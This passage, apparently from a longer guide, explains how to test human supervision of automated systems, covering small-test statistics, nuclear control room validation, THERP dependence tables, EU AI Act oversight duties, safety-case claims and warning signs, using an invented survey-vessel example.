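Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. An arrangement that catches 80% of drifts has a 33% chance of catching every drift in a five-run test. If a test produces 12 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the result can't distinguish a dangerous arrangement from one that works as calculated.

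These figures assume that each run is independent. If four operators do five runs each, and each operator either always catches the drift or always misses it, the test has only four independent results. Twenty successes would then support a detection rate of only 47%. Tan and colleagues found that people differ a great deal in how readily they report a fault, so testing 20 people once each gives the owner more information than testing four people five times each.

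Testing the links separately is cheaper than relying on complete runs alone. Display logs from a few hundred hours of normal work show how often operators look, and a short exercise with many recorded readings shows how often they recognise a drift. The owner can combine the two using the earlier formulas. But people may judge readings more carefully in an exercise than during a busy watch, so the owner still needs a smaller number of complete runs to check the combined figure.

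### Validating a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry has a formal version of this test called integrated system validation. Operators work through scenarios in a simulator that reproduces the control room, including its noise and any delay in its readings. The NRC expects a reactor's developer to test the minimum crew as well as the normal one, and to include a shift handover. The participants should be licensed operators who did not help design the control room, have not taken part in earlier evaluations and are not known as especially good performers. They should train until their performance is steady, but not on the test scenarios.

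The developer must also set pass criteria for each measure, allow a margin because real performance may vary more than test performance, and list the test's limitations. For example, the NRC notes that a test may lack the conflict between production and safety that operators face at work. This limitation would apply to the survey station, where a needless stop annoys a real client.

All of this is good practice for any supervised system, but the NRC's validation criteria don't set a minimum number of crews or a required probability of success. They cover normal operation, sudden disturbances and accidents but don't single out faults that grow slowly, so the validation tests a gradual fault only if someone chooses to include one.

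Tests of crew size have tended to concentrate on busy periods. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, wanted six operators to run 12 reactors from one control room. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, two crews each completed three scenarios in August 2016. NuScale chose the scenarios for their high workload, safety impact and risk. If we count these as six independent successes, they show only that the success rate is above about 61%. An NRC report on reduced crews covered eight crews, but its five scenarios were all accidents, such as a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Neither set of scenarios shows whether a crew would notice a slow drift during a quiet night.

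NuScale later proposed three operators and no shift technical advisor, the engineer who advises a crew during an emergency. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains why NRC staff accepted a plan without the advisor. They relied on a staffing test, an analysis of the operators' tasks, the reactor's low dependence on human action and the ample time to call for help. Together, these are a stronger argument than a few successful test runs alone, provided that the crew realises it needs help.

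The same guidance covers a new licensing route in which developers propose their own minimum crew and must state how quickly an engineer can respond to a request for help. The NRC measures the time the engineer takes to answer the request or reach the operators, not the time needed to understand the situation.

### Calculating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task, so that engineers can include those failures when they calculate overall risk. THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983, accounts for the tendency of two people to make the same mistake. The table shows the results of THERP's formulas for two operators who would each miss 20% of drifts when working alone.

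| Dependence | Chance that the second misses if the first has | Result for *P* = 20% | Chance that at least one catches the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *P* | 20% | 96% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 24% | 95% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 31% | 94% |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 60% | 88% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 80% |

An analyst chooses the level by judgement. Two operators who work side by side and read the same chart probably belong in one of the last two rows. Dependence matters even more for people who seldom fail. If two operators each miss 1% of faults, both miss one fault in 10,000 when they are independent and about one in 200 when dependence is high.

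Slow faults fit less well into THERP's standard estimate for diagnosis, which measures time from a compelling signal, such as a group of alarms. An hour after that signal, the estimated chance that the crew has still not diagnosed the problem is about 1 in 10,000. The survey vessel's drift gives no such signal. An analyst who measured time from the start of the drift would assume that the operator had 95 minutes to diagnose it and a negligible chance of failing, although the operator in our example misses one drift in five. The analysis therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance that the operator notices anything is wrong.

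Any assumed response time also needs to be tested with real people. US certification practice allowed four seconds for responding to an obvious autopilot malfunction, with one second for detection and a three-second delay before recovery. When Beringer and Harris simulated a roll that was easy to notice, even the pilots who disconnected the autopilot straight away took 5.9 seconds on average. The NRC similarly tells reactor developers to use the validation test to check the assumptions about important human actions in their reliability analysis.

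### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

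These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

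A gradual fault is an anomaly, so Article 14 covers it in principle. But the article sets no detection rate, time limit, maximum workload or check interval. It specifies how many people are needed only for biometric identification, where two must normally confirm a match separately. A provider could supply a clear manual, a monitoring screen and a stop button without knowing whether a busy person would press it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

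Making people aware of automation bias helps, but not enough to replace a performance test. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had volunteers classify images of fictitious tissue samples with an AI aid that made systematic mistakes. A warning about AI errors made them less likely to pick up the aid's bias, but people with the aid still made more errors than people without it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The survey operator's bias also depends heavily on workload and on a year without faults, neither of which the autopilot's manufacturer controls.

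### Writing the claim

A safety case is a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many arrangements rest on a sentence such as "An operator will monitor the vessels and intervene if necessary." No test could show this to be false, because it doesn't specify the faults, the deadline or how often the operator may fail. A useful claim for the survey station would look more like this:

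| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault | One vessel's position estimate drifts, and the autopilot follows it |
| Drift rate | 3 m a minute; the claim does not cover other rates |
| Workload | Four vessels, with up to 14 route or sonar requests an hour |
| Crew | One trained operator on a four-hour day watch, with a backup who can arrive within 30 minutes |
| Performance | The operator stops the vessel before the error reaches 300 m in at least 70% of cases |
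| Evidence | 48 successes in 59 unannounced simulator runs, each with a different operator |
| If the operator misses it | A depth alarm that uses the echo sounder stops the vessel, and fails no more than once in 100 times |
| When the claim lapses | The average check interval exceeds 20 minutes in any month, or the station adds a fifth vessel |

In this invented test, the operators succeeded in 81% of 59 runs. With that number of runs, we can be 95% confident only that their true success rate is at least about 71%. The claimed rate is therefore 70%, rounded down.

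Stating the probability lets the owner estimate how many drifts the operator will miss. Four vessels that run all year accumulate about 35,000 hours. At one drift per 1,000 hours, they will have about 35 drifts a year, and an operator who misses 30% will miss about ten. Even an operator who catches 95% will miss nearly two, so the operator alone is not enough at this fault rate. With the depth alarm, the expected number of groundings falls to about one in ten years, provided that the alarm is no more likely to fail when the operator has missed the drift. The echo sounder measures depth directly, so a false position does not affect it.

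A precise claim also shows what the owner has not tested. In this example, the claim does not cover night watches, the slow drift or a satellite fault that affects all four vessels.

### Warning signs in operation

A test measures how the station performs on the day of the test. Afterwards, operators may check less often, the workload may grow and new staff may join. The most direct warning that the results may no longer hold is a longer interval between checks, which the display logs record month by month. Several other warning signs are also easy to measure.

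If clients or data analysts report drifts that operators missed, the owner should count them. Suppose analysts reprocess a year of sonar data and find 15 drifts, nine of which the operators had reported at the time. The operators' detection rate is then about 60%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from 32% to 84%. This estimate comes from real faults, so it is not inflated by the expectations people bring to a test.

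**Operators acknowledge alarms without looking.** Software can measure the share of silenced alarms after which the operator opens the position display within, say, two minutes. If that share falls, operators have probably stopped believing the alarm, and the owner should reduce false alarms before reminding anyone to respond.

**The log shows too little variation.** Genuine position checks are noisy, so the chance that 20 in a row all fall within 30 m is about 1 in 2,000. A log like that suggests that someone is copying earlier entries or writing down what they expect to see.

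**A year without a needless stop is a warning sign.** Under the two-reading rule, noise alone should cause operators to stop a healthy vessel about four times a year at a station that runs day and night. The chance of no such stops in a year is only about 2%, so if there are none, it is more likely that operators are no longer making the checks or no longer following the rule.
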